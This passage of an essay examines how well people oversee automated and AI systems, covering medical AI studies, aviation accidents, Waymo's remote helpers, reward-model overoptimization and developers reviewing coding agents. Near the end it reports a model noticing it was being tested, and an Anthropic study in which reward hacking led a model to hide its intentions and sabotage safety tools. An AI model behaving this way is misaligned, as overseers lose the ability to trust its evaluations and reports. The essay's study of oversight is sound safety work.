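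Half of them also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For a biased model, the map might highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to the diagnosis. Even with this clue, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over no explanation could easily be due to chance. Explanations may not add much to sound advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and highlighting the relevant parts of the scan raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant.

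*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that is closer to a change in conditions because the aid was reliable at first. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table averages the two rates, weighted by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions in those 40 cases.

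| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The aid's suggestions alone were right in 70% of those 40 cases. With the aid, the most experienced radiologists scored about one percentage point higher than this, and the other two groups scored about six and eight points lower. Neighbouring categories on the scale can be hard to tell apart, so the radiologists would probably do better at deciding whom to recall for tests than they did at confirming correct suggestions. But this difficulty cannot explain such a large fall in accuracy when the suggestion was wrong.

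Reviewers fixed only 20% to 46% of errors here (f in the earlier notation). A hospital that based its estimate of f on how well its radiologists read mammograms unaided would set it far too high.

### Access to the original facts

People do better when they can check the facts behind the advice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. The tool uses public records to predict events such as the child's removal from home. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, it marks the report for mandatory investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

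The county later discovered a fault that had entered zeros for some facts in the records, so screeners had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions through 2017. Screeners had investigated 66% of all reports marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake.

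Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. After the investigations, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in this range. Scores that were too high clearly affected decisions only at the top of the scale.

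De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners coped so well because they had heard the call, could look up the correct records themselves, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It's an open question whether screeners who have always had the tool would do as well.

The evidence is not clear, because a screener who ignored the tool would also seem to correct it. The call and the records point towards the right score even when the tool's score is wrong. Screeners did not ignore the tool completely, since they investigated 58% of the highest-risk reports before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards. But the study can't show how many of the wrongly marked reports they would have dropped if the tool had not marked them.

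This was also a database fault that did not reflect any change in the families. The screeners' experience still applied, and they could find the correct facts in a few clicks. If a new drug had changed which families were at risk, their experience might have been out of date, like the tool.

### Unfamiliar cases

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) trained simple models on part of a population and used the rest as unfamiliar cases, so that reviewers would face a real difference between old and new cases. For two tasks about crime, the researchers trained the models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, then tested them on younger defendants as well. In the third task, the model learned to identify people's professions from longer online biographies and was then tested on shorter ones as well. About 1,300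 online workers took part in each task, and each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table shows the accuracy of the AI and of people working separately.

| Task | AI, familiar | AI, unfamiliar | People, familiar | People, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the defendant break the terms of release before trial? | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Will the defendant reoffend within two years? | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
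| What is this person's profession? | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

On familiar cases, people assisted by the AI did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks, much as the meta-analyses of human-AI combinations would predict. On unfamiliar cases, the gap narrowed in all three. It became too small to distinguish from zero in the crime tasks, but assisted people were still clearly worse than the AI in the biography task.

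Human involvement did less harm here when cases were unfamiliar, but it never clearly helped. The common view is therefore right that oversight compares better when conditions change, but wrong that it brings a benefit. The AI's decline had made it much easier for reviewers to improve on its predictions. In the first task, a reviewer has to be 2.2 times as likely to fix a wrong prediction as to spoil a correct one before review helps on familiar cases. On unfamiliar cases the ratio is only 1.2, and the participants still did not clearly exceed it.

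The type of improvement also depended on the task. In the pretrial release task, participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong predictions when cases were unfamiliar. In the biography task, they mainly overruled fewer of its correct ones, perhaps because a short text left them less sure of their own opinion. Liu and colleagues also let some participants change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. In the crime tasks, these participants found the AI more useful but were no more accurate.

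The participants were online workers rather than judges, and the researchers split the data so that the AI's accuracy would fall as much as possible. The results are therefore weak evidence of how experts would perform after a change that nobody designed.

Almost no one seems to have tested how clinicians using the models of 2026 would cope with a changed population of patients. The newer trials test whether AI helps, or whether people resist wrong advice, in ordinary cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, although the model did well alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped a great deal and wrong advice made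 them less accurate than they were unaided.

### Reporting that the tool has failed

In Michigan, the hospital switched off a tool because nurses complained about it, though nobody showed that the nurses had been correcting its mistakes. In Allegheny County, screeners seem to have corrected many mistakes without realising that the tool was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues imply that the screeners did not notice the fault when they suggest that displaying the tool's inputs might have helped them detect it.

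To correct a case, a reviewer has to be right about that case. To show that a tool has failed, reviewers need only disagree with it more often than they used to, and an organisation can pool the disagreements of many people. In a yes/no task,

override rate = e·f + (1 − e)·h = h + e·(f − h)

with e, f and h as before. Take the reviewers from the earlier worked example, who fix 30% of errors and spoil 2% of correct outputs. If the model's error rate rises from 5% to 40%, their override rate rises from 3.4% to 13.2%. In a department with 500 cases a week, that means about 66 overrides instead of 17, when chance alone would usually move the number by about 4. The reviewers still leave 29% of the cases wrong, but anyone who counts their overrides will know within a week that something has changed.

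Liu and colleagues' results partly support this. In the crime tasks, participants agreed with the AI about 10 percentage points less often on unfamiliar cases, so a count of disagreements could have revealed the shift even though the participants couldn't beat the AI. But in the biography task they agreed slightly more often on unfamiliar cases, so a count would have given no warning. The formula also shows that if reviewers are as likely to spoil a correct output as to fix a wrong one, their override rate stays the same however bad the model becomes. Overrides can also rise when nothing is wrong with the model, as when the bail judges reacted to an unrelated violent crime. A rise in overrides is therefore a reason to check the tool against outcomes, but it isn't enough to show that the tool has failed.

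The evidence modestly favors relying on people to report a failing tool over relying on them to correct its individual outputs. Most of the experiments on correction are discouraging, and the encouraging field study comes from a setting where people could look up the correct facts. The evidence for reporting is one documented success, in which people noticed the fault because it gave them extra work. Staff apparently did not report the sepsis model's earlier misses or the wrong scores in Allegheny County, neither of which gave them more to do.

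Whether to withdraw a tool is also a different question from whether to review its outputs. The alternative is now people working without the tool, which is the baseline that Jabbour and colleagues used. If a share p of an aid's predictions is as bad as those of their biased models and the rest are sound, the aid changes clinicians' accuracy by

2.9·(1 − p) − 11.3·p percentage points

This is zero when p is about 20%. On these figures, a hospital should switch the aid off if it has become biased for more than one patient in five, and could keep it on during repairs if the share is smaller. The threshold would differ for other tools and faults. The calculation also assumes that clinicians can still diagnose as well without the aid as they did before they had it, which may not be true if they have relied on it for years.

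Michigan's decision was easier than most because the model it gave up could not predict sepsis before staff had begun to test or treat the patient. If a tool regularly finds patients whom doctors would miss, switching it off can lead to deaths, and a hospital would need a better reason than a complaint about the number of alerts.

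## People supervising automation that rarely fails

The Michigan hospital could debate its sepsis alerts while nurses went on treating patients. A person supervising an automated aircraft or car may have only minutes or seconds to step in. Premise 4 of the common view is that people can act well on a change once they notice it. Acting well is hardest in jobs like these, where the automation almost never fails and the person spends nearly all their time watching.

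### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic case against relying on a person to supervise automation that rarely fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants that run continuous processes, with some examples from cockpits.

Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators slow and unreliable. They automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators, who in practice watch the system and take over when it fails.

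Taking over from automation requires practice. An experienced operator can bring the process smoothly to its new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has only monitored the process for two years may control it like a beginner. If the process then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own corrections.

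An unusual fault also calls for a new plan, and only someone who understands the plant can make one. Operators gain that understanding by running the plant and seeing what their actions do. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County may have had the same advantage, because they had learned their job before the tool arrived.

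Even an expert needs to know what the plant is doing now. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. The process is probably already behaving abnormally, so the supervisor needs more skill than ordinary control requires.

Watching an automated system is hardly easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A control system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If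 a window leaks more and more heat, a thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees, and the temperature falls only after the heater reaches its limit.

Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. On this argument, people matter most in abnormal conditions, but an organisation can't leave them with nothing to do in normal conditions and expect them to be able to step in when needed.

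Much of Bainbridge's evidence came from small studies and anecdotes, such as one about a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument three decades later with case studies from three fields. Technology had become faster and more reliable, but the same difficulties remained.

### Attention to a system that works

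*Automation complacency* is reduced checking of an automated system that has been reliable. In the standard review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Both experts and beginners show it, and simple practice does not remove it.

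Some of what gets called complacency is sensible. A nurse with six patients would be foolish to keep rechecking a monitor that has been right all year. But the nurse's habits are suited to the monitor's past failure rate. If the monitor starts failing more often, the nurse will no longer be making the checks that would reveal it.

People also miss rare things when they look at every case. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

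A much larger data set comes from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Some of these misses come from haste, because people get used to answering "nothing there" and press the button too soon. In one experiment, they caught many of their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. Other misses may reflect good reasoning about probabilities. Suppose a blurry shape is 20 times as likely to appear in a bag with a knife as in a bag without one. A bag showing that shape has a 95% chance of holding a knife if half of all bags do, but only a 17% chance if 1% do. It may therefore be reasonable for a screener to let more blurry shapes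 through when knives are rare, depending on how much trouble it is to open a bag.

In either case, f, the share of a model's errors that a reviewer fixes, depends on how common errors have been. Suppose a model has made one error per 1,000 outputs for years, then suddenly starts making 50, and reviewers catch errors at the rates in the game. Reviewers who still search as they did before the shift catch about 13 of the 50. Once they have adjusted to the new rate, they catch 46. A reviewer of a reliable system may therefore perform worst early in a crisis, which is when analysts and crowd forecasters seemed to have their largest advantage.

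Researchers have had little success in preventing people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was occasionally giving people a burst of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

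A similar idea is to plant known targets among ordinary cases. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted targets with feedback reduced misses, but mostly for the type of target planted. An organisation could use this method to keep its reviewers alert to failures it can imagine, but would gain much less protection against unforeseen kinds of failure, which a change in conditions often produces. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases was no more effective than having two people screen each case.

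### More automation and harder takeovers

If Bainbridge is right, automating more of a task should improve ordinary performance and make failures harder to handle. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested this. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, such as a system that only diagnoses a fault and one that also chooses the remedy. The researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated the rank correlation between the two, which runs from −1 to 1.

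| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern was stronger in experiments that compared automation that informs people with automation that also selects the action, where the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This suggests letting people make some of the decisions if they may have to take over. But only two of these experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks.

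The participants were mostly students, and the correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, think the selection of experiments was reasonable but doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace. They argue that large technical systems behave in ways nobody can deduce from simple ones, and they prefer to start from observations of real settings.

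### Endoscopists after working with AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few field studies of skill loss. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 that marks suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 participating endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

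| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is larger than chance would easily produce, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists had come to rely on the AI and searched less carefully without it.

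There are good reasons to doubt this. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer growths. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

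The last row of the table adds to the doubt. An earlier trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about a fifth. If the patients and working conditions had stayed the same, detection with the AI on should have been well above 28.4%, but it was slightly below. A different mix of patients, or some other change, may have lowered detection on all days. Alternatively, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated the AI's benefit because the doctors working without it had also grown used to having it.

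The doctors also still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they are unlikely to have lost skill from lack of practice. It is more plausible that they got into the habit of waiting for the marker to appear, which would probably be easier to reverse.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed a single hospital for three years after it put an AI system in half its endoscopy rooms. In 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI did not decline over time, and the doctors who had been better at the start seemed to improve. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

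*Augmentation or erosion* searched the literature and found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI only in the Polish study. In a reply to letters about that study, Budzyń and two of the other researchers called it hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials. So the evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills is thin, and none of it concerns people who have stopped practising altogether, which was Bainbridge's concern.

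### Two emergencies in the air

Pilots train for emergencies more than almost anyone, and investigators record in detail what happens when automation stops helping them. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on autopilot. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.)

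The readings recovered within about a minute, and holding the aircraft roughly level until then would probably have been enough. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

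The stall warning became misleading because the computer treated very low speed readings as invalid. The warning stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall, then started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and the readings became valid. The BEA also found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there.

Qantas flight 32 suffered far more physical damage. On 4 November 2010, a few minutes after the Airbus A380 left Singapore, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments cut through wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics in the wing. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2013 report, the aircraft's monitoring system then displayed dozens of messages, many with a procedure to follow. No checklist covered that combination of faults.

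The crew kept the aircraft in a holding pattern near the airport and spent about 50 minutes reviewing the messages. They did not carry out every procedure, and decided against transferring fuel between tanks because they could not be sure the fuel system was intact. They worked out whether the runway was long enough, tested how the aircraft handled at lower speeds, and landed less than two hours after the failure. None of the 469 people on board was hurt.

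| | Air France 447 | Qantas 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the aircraft | Temporary loss of speed readings | Severe, to several systems |
| Autopilot | Disconnected at once | Available for most of the flight |
| Time from failure to the end of the flight | 4 minutes 23 seconds | Under two hours |
| Pilots in the cockpit | Two, later three | Five, because two senior captains were there for a check flight |
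| Signs of the problem | Contradictory | Many, but the engine failure was obvious |

The Qantas pilots had time to build up a picture of the situation, as Bainbridge's manual operators did by coming in early. The autopilot could hold the aircraft steady while they thought, and with five people in the cockpit, some could check the others' reasoning. The Air France pilots had to fly by hand, in a condition they had not practised, before they understood what had happened.

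Two flights can't show which of these differences mattered most, and people compare these two because one ended well and the other badly. Other crews had also lost their speed readings to ice but flown on safely, so the Air France handover was difficult but not impossible. The Qantas crew had also spent most of their working lives supervising an autopilot, and they still coped. Their case supports premise 4 where people have time, colleagues and a stable system, but many human overseers have none of these.

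### When every vehicle asks at once

A person can also be fully able to help and still be busy with someone else. Some self-driving taxis ask a remote operator for advice when they are unsure. If N vehicles each ask once every T minutes, and each request takes s minutes, the number of operators at work at any moment averages

N · s / T

If 1,000 vehicles each need help once every ten hours, and each request takes an operator two minutes, the work occupies 3.3 operators on average, so four can keep up. If each vehicle needs help every ten minutes, the work occupies 200.

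Four operators is the minimum. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes with four operators and seven seconds with six. Two extra operators are therefore enough to handle random variation in requests, but they make almost no difference when a change in conditions causes every vehicle to need help at the same time for the same reason.

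Suppose each vehicle now needs help after every eight minutes of driving and stops until an operator has helped it. Four operators can answer 120 requests an hour. Once the queue has built up, about 16 of the 1,000 vehicles are driving at any moment, four are getting help, and 980 are waiting. The operators are as skilled as they were the day before, and they may answer every request correctly.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, stopped at or in the middle of dark junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around the cars.

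Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a person's confirmation that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. Requests spiked, a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

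This is Waymo's own explanation, and it may be incomplete. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, which could have cut cars off from their remote helpers however short the queue was. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking one another. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote helpers deal with each car separately.

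Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each request took two minutes, 70 agents could help each vehicle about once every 86 minutes. That would be ample on an ordinary day, but far too little if all the cars in a city needed help at every other junction.

Outsiders can't do this calculation properly because they don't know how often the cars request remote help. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies for this figure, along with other questions about their remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of them disclosed it.

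Oversight teams are usually staffed for a typical number of requests, but the common view is that people contribute most when conditions change, which is when the number of requests is least typical. If a person approves every decision, the queue stays the same length in a crisis, though each decision may take longer. But the queue can grow a hundredfold in an hour if the system refers only uncertain cases to people.

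### Keeping people ready

Defenders of human oversight can answer that these are problems of design and training. Simulators, the most familiar remedy, let people practise emergencies they might otherwise meet once in a career. High-altitude practice with faulty speed readings might well have helped the Air France crew. But Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Drilling fixed responses prepares people only for the faults their trainers have foreseen, so she recommends using simulators to teach general strategies for working out what is wrong. The Qantas crew needed that sort of skill when they decided which procedures to leave out.

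Regular manual work can help maintain attention as well as skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift. Later experiments support this, and *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the benefit of periodically returning control to the operator as well established. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled periods when endoscopists work with the AI switched off, and separate records of their performance with and without it.

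Practising without the AI may harm patients when the AI is working well. In the Polish centres, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas was 2.9 percentage points higher with the AI on than with it off. If that difference is due to the AI, a centre that switches it off for 100 of every 1,000 patients will find adenomas in about three fewer of those 100. Whether the practice is worthwhile depends on how often the AI fails and how much worse unpractised doctors would be, and nobody has good figures for either. Practice on a simulator avoids the harm to patients but probably teaches less.

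A gradual handover gives people time to understand the situation before they have to act. The automation could keep the aircraft level, or the car moving slowly in its lane, while the person catches up. This may conflict with Bainbridge's other advice that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a system that slowly gets worse without an alarm hides the problem, as the thermostat does. To follow both pieces of advice, the system would have to signal the failure at once and hand over control later, which is possible only if it can still do part of the job.

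Bainbridge thought failures that develop within seconds required a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can pull over, and once it has stopped safely it no longer needs a response within seconds.

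The San Francisco outage complicates this remedy, because stopping caused harm when many cars did it in the same streets, even though it was safe for each car individually. In an earthquake or a large fire, hundreds of stationary cars could block ambulances. A plan for stopping safely therefore has to include where the cars will stop and remain safe when the whole fleet stops at once.

Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began an update that gives the cars information about power cuts, so they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer requests for help. Both measures replace thousands of human answers with a few decisions about the whole fleet, which a small team can make even when every car needs help.

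## Changes of conditions in AI training and deployment

The San Francisco power cut came from outside Waymo. For general AI systems such as chatbots and *AI agents* (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves), many of the most important changes come from the people who build and use them. Somebody often knows the date of such a change in advance, which makes premise 3 easier to satisfy than it was in a pandemic.

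### What counts as a change

| Change | What is new | Who can know first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How often the system errs, and how | The developer who releases it |
| New tools or permissions | What an error can do | Whoever grants them |
| New kind of task or user | The inputs | Often nobody, until someone looks at the requests |
| Move from testing to live use | The consequences, and perhaps the model's behaviour | The developer, if the test works as intended |
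| Further training | The model itself, a little at each step | The developer, but only by measuring |

A new kind of task is a covariate shift, in the terminology used earlier. A new model version is a regime change for the reviewer, even though the world stays the same, because the reviewer learns from the model's outputs and the process that generates them has permanently changed. Months of experience with the old version's mistakes may now mislead the reviewer.

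Accuracy scores don't show how much review a new version needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work, and the other needed them to review 29.6%.

New permissions can make review more valuable even if the model makes errors no more often. If an agent that could only draft emails can now send them, its error rate e is unchanged, but the saving from correcting an error, a in the earlier formula, is larger. People who hold the common view concentrate on rises in e and tend to overlook rises in a.

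The move from testing to live use is harder to assess, because a model may recognise a test. Anthropic gave one of its Claude models fictional opportunities to commit serious crimes. In all three scenarios, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations (*Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, 2025, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison).

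### Reward models and fresh labels

Developers also cause a change of conditions on purpose, by training. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues described a method for training a system on human judgments in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. People look at pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A program then fits a *reward model*, which gives each output a score r such that

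P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If output A scores 2 and output B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the main model to produce high-scoring outputs. The reward model saves a lot of labour because it can score millions of outputs after people have judged thousands.

The reward model scores the main model's outputs, so training the main model changes the reward model's inputs. Ordinary covariate shift has no particular direction, but this shift is toward the outputs that score highest, including those the reward model overrates. Suppose people preferred longer answers because these usually contained more information, and the reward model learned to reward length. This does little harm while every answer has between 50 and 200 words. After enough training, the main model may write 2,000-word answers that score very well but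 that nobody wants to read.

Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in video games. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, and the results were usually poor when they collected them all at the start instead. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people about outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. They measured how far the main model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Under reinforcement learning, the improvement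 in the true score roughly followed

true score = d · (α − β · ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks when ln d = α/β − 1 and then falls. It returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Meanwhile, the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score cannot see the peak.

A few fresh human labels can show whether training is still improving a model. If people compare this week's model with last week's on 100 requests, chance moves the result by about 5 percentage points. A 60% preference for the newer model is therefore fairly good evidence of progress, while 40% suggests that training has gone too far. Repairing the reward model takes more labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

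Later work suggests that fresh data help more at some stages of training than at others. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between outputs without a separate reward model. Comparisons between the model's own current outputs were about three times as effective as a fixed set for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The paper's explanation is that a model first needs varied examples of what people prefer, and only later benefits from high-quality comparisons of its own outputs. The study varied where the outputs came from more than who judged them, so it is indirect evidence about human labels.

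The situations that the labels cover also matter. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper by Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding environments from Claude's development. The model learned to cheat. Without being trained to, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools. Further training on human preferences, using chat-like requests, made it behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent, though more varied safety training helped.

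In training, the common view is fairly accurate. Human judgments seem to add most when the model's outputs have shifted away from those people judged before, and in situations that earlier judgments didn't cover. But these judgments improve the model, whereas a reviewer's override changes only one output. They also help only if people can judge the new outputs. For example, new labels on proofs will be unreliable if the labeler can't tell a correct proof from a plausible one.

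### How people oversee agents

After release, the overseer is often an ordinary user. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. Most gave their agents small tasks, which made watching less necessary.

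Reading all the code took too long, so developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Developers also trusted agents more in areas they didn't know. One accepted an agent's use of an unfamiliar software library because there seemed to be no alternative. Another released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier.

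This seems to count against the common view that people contribute more in unfamiliar conditions. But conditions that are unfamiliar to the person may be familiar to the model. A coding model was trained on a great deal of Go code, so a developer who doesn't know Go may be sensible to defer to it. Deferring is dangerous when the task is new to both, and a developer who doesn't know the field is unlikely to be able to tell whether the task is new to the model. One participant gave two different agents the same request and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

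Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how a much larger number of users worked with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Users therefore seem to move from approving each step ("in the loop") to stepping in when something looks wrong ("on the loop"), which could be a more efficient kind of oversight. But part of the rise in interruptions may occur only because users who approve every step can refuse one without interrupting. The figures also do not show whether the interruptions were justified, so f and h cannot be estimated from them.

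*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment relevant to f, in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had a flaw that made the supplied checks fail in two others. In the remaining two, the flaw was silent, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

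People readily noticed the visible failures but left the silent flaw in place in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had looked for problems, and the table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the flaw | 35 |
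| Recognised the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more flaws in other ways. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the flaw. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. Five participants produced this kind of evidence in their tasks but did not recognize what it meant.

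The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent flaws and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An organisation that wants better reviewers should probably look for people who know the subject, even if they have rarely used an agent.

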